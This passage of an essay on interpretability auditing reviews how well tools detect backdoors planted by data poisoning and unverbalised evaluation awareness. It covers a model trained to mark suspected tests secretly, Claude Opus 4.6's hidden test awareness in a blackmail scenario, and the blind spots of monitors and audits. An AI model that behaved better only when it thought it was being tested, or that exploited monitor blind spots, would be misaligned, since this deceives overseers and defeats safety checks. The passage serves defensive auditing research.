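| Activations, logit lens | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Output probabilities | 1 | Above 8,000 | 1 | 1 |

No method worked against every kind of concealment. Shuffling the hidden units pushed the best method's answer out of the top hundred, even though it doesn't change what the model computes. The researchers recommend using methods from both families.

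The rankings leave out layers 0–7 because the weight comparison ranked the target words poorly there for every backdoor, even with the improved lens. The fine-tuning may not have written the behaviour into those layers, or it may have done so in a form the lens could not translate. The study can't separate these explanations, since training could have put the backdoor in any layer.

The way the study combines layers also matters:

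combined score of a word = sum over layers 8–31 of 1 / (60 + the word's rank in that layer)

A word that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or 0.34, while a word that ranks first in one layer and around 5,000th in the others scores about 0.02. The formula therefore gives higher scores to behaviours that appear at many depths, and it could rank one confined to a few layers too low to be noticed. The study also reports each word's best rank in any layer, which would reveal such a case, but an auditor would then have 24 lists to read.

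The search for the trigger uses the layers that the search for the behaviour leaves out. It examines the matrices that read from the residual stream to find which words they have learned to respond to. In layers 0–7, the stream still mostly encodes the current word, so a trigger word's representation there is much the same with or without its original context. This search ranked a trigger word first or second for "BadMagic" and for two backdoors whose trigger was a topic. For the other two backdoors, it ranked the trigger only 112th and 811th. The early layers can therefore be very informative, at least about what a model has learned to respond to.

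Finding a trigger word does not prove that it triggers anything. The researchers trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. For those three backdoors, the search ranked the trigger about as highly in the controls. Poisoned examples made up 20–50% of the training data, far more than a careful attacker might use, so these success rates are probably optimistic.

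### Hidden evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better during it without mentioning why. Detecting this from the model's internals is hard to study because researchers have no independent record of what the model recognised. To provide one, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trains a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer when it takes a prompt for an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning this in its reasoning. On a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions, § appeared in 99.7% of answers. When the instructions said that the model was not being evaluated, § appeared in under 1% of answers on every dataset.

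The researchers then tried to predict the symbol § from the model's activations before it appeared. They built every tool on the original model so none could learn what § meant. Each score below is the probability that a case with the symbol ranked above one without it, where chance is 0.5.

| Tool | Versions tried | Best median score over four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 10 | 0.661 |
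| Jacobian lens | 22 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 18 | 0.632 |

On one of the four datasets, no tool's best version did clearly better than chance. The scores also overstate how well the tools work, because each comes from the best of many versions tested on the same data. The activation oracle did best at a relative depth of 0.75, but the Jacobian lens readouts were averaged over a fixed range of layers, so the study offers little evidence on whether earlier layers would have done better or worse.

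A failed readout should not reassure an auditor, because a direction can affect a behaviour without predicting it at the place being read. In one case, a direction that another group had derived from contrasting prompts predicted the symbol no better than chance, with a median of 0.485. Yet adding this direction to the residual stream at relative depths of about 0.13 to 0.44 raised the symbol's frequency on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%. This doesn't prove that the model relies on the direction, since steering can work through routes that the model does not normally use.

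Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success comparing groups of prompts. They read 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware of being tested if any description mentioned a test. The share of responses counted as aware exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% for ordinary coding sessions. On seven of those ten evaluations, the model never mentioned a test in its written output.

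The autoencoder also produced false negatives in a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, missing some of the cases in which the model said it was being tested. This is partly because the descriptions covered only 50 tokens sampled from a response of several thousand. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's mention of the test did not refer to it.

### When any signal will do

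The bias may matter less than the invented example implies. A hidden mechanism can affect an answer only by changing the input to later layers, so even an early mechanism must leave some trace in them. An auditor checking whether something is wrong needs to find that trace but doesn't need to locate its origin.

Suppose half of the early mechanisms that the audit missed leave a trace in late layers, and the tool finds those traces 90% of the time. The audit would then catch about 32 of the 70 it had missed, and the chance of a hidden mechanism after a clean result would fall from 9.1% to 5.7%.

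Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt in English. The autoencoder, applied two thirds of the way through the model, showed that the model had settled on the user's supposed native language long before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response. They identified the cause without locating a circuit. Similarly, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the Jacobian lens showed the words "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

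In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the Google DeepMind interpretability team describes turning from ambitious reverse-engineering toward working directly on safety problems and judging methods by their empirical results. By that standard, a late readout that catches bad behaviour is a good tool, even if it misses the behaviour's origin.

This is a strong argument for using late readouts as alarms, but a weaker one for treating the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety, because the auditor may not recognise a trace. In the model with the planted objective, the late layers still carried the individual habits, but the autoencoder no longer showed what connected them. A late signal for "whale" on a triggered prompt looks the same as one produced by an innocent plan to mention whales. The trace may also exist only on prompts that activate the mechanism,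 which the auditor may never try.

### Repairs aimed at the wrong place

Locating a mechanism correctly matters more when someone tries to remove it. In the model with components E, L and B, a direct readout identifies L, but deleting L leaves three quarters of the behaviour intact. Anyone who checked only that L was inactive would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

Repairs to real models have gone wrong in similar ways. In Alam's reproduction, masking the supposed bias heads did not reduce biased answers. When Chang and colleagues erased one memorized text from GPT-2 XL by intervening in layer 1, they also damaged the model's memory of other texts.

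Fraser-Taliente and colleagues met a milder version of this problem when they tried to change a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". They edited the autoencoder's description to say "mouse", converted both descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The edit worked about half the time. They suggest that the plan may have most of its influence at a different layer, be spread over several tokens, or be poorly reconstructed. Replacing the state outright had no effect in Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they applied it at the layer where earlier research had located the plan. This fits the idea that the layer matters, but it is only suggestive because the two models differ in many other ways.

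Location matters even though Hase and colleagues found that a fact can be edited almost anywhere, because overwriting an answer is easier than removing the mechanism behind it. An edit in a late layer can hide an early signal that remains available to other parts of the network and on other prompts.

### Where practice stands

Some companies already use interpretability to check their models. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.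 Another reason is that investigations of real incidents often depend on finding out what a model was representing internally when it acted.

Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. That seems right given the results on evaluation awareness. A monitor that catches some cases is useful alongside other safeguards, but its false negatives matter much more if no other safeguard can catch them.

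Outside auditors have also gained more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations that will examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from within: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. One of their four questions is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward gaming.

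OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but also says that it falls short of the pledge. Apollo Research did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. That right could be valuable because readers can't judge a clean result without knowing which layers the auditors could read and what they could change.

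### Checks an auditor can ask for

To measure false negatives at different depths, the auditor or someone at the company has to alter the model and sometimes train copies of it, so permission to look at activations is not enough.

To interpret a direction's score, an auditor needs to know what random directions score in the same layer. Suppose one direction scores 0.4 in layer 3 and another scores 2.0 in layer 28, while random directions average 0.1 and 1.8 in those layers. The early direction scores four times the random average and the late one only slightly above it, so the early direction stands out more despite its lower raw score. In the backdoor study, this kind of comparison showed that one variant of the trigger search did no better than chance. The variant ranked the trigger for a fixed reply 5,772nd, while random directions ranked it 3,388th. For comparisons between models, the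 equivalent control is a model trained on the same prompts without the bad behaviour.

Planting a positive control at several depths is the only check here that directly estimates the detection rates in the invented example. The developer trains a harmless quirk into several copies of the model, allowing weights to change only in the first, middle or last third of the layers in each copy. After confirming that every copy shows the quirk, the developer mixes them with unmodified copies and gives them all to auditors who don't know which is which. The three exercises described above planted a behaviour without restricting which layers training could change.

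Testing more copies gives a tighter bound on the miss rate. If the auditors find all ten quirks planted in the first third of the layers, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Finding thirty out of thirty would lower that limit to just under 10%. A quirk from a short burst of fine-tuning may be easier to find than a mechanism that formed over the whole of training, so the measured rates may be optimistic. Restricting which weights can change also doesn't fully control where the behaviour is computed, because a change in an early layer may work by activating existing mechanisms in later ones.

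An auditor who relies on gradient estimates can ask for exact patching wherever Zhang and Wang's reliability score is high, which marks the estimate as doubtful. It is also worth patching a random sample of components with low estimates, with the same number from each third of the network, to check whether the estimates are too low in early layers in particular. For a lens or a probe, the equivalent check is to remove or swap the direction it reads and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

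Removing components one at a time can miss any that have a backup, but testing every combination is impractical. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and GPT-2 XL has about 719,000. Conditional co-ablation narrows the search, but it starts from the components already found. If those are mainly in late layers, the auditor should also remove groups of early components together. The auditor should compare the effect of removing each group with that of removing random groups of the same size from the same layers, and also test each removal on unrelated tasks.
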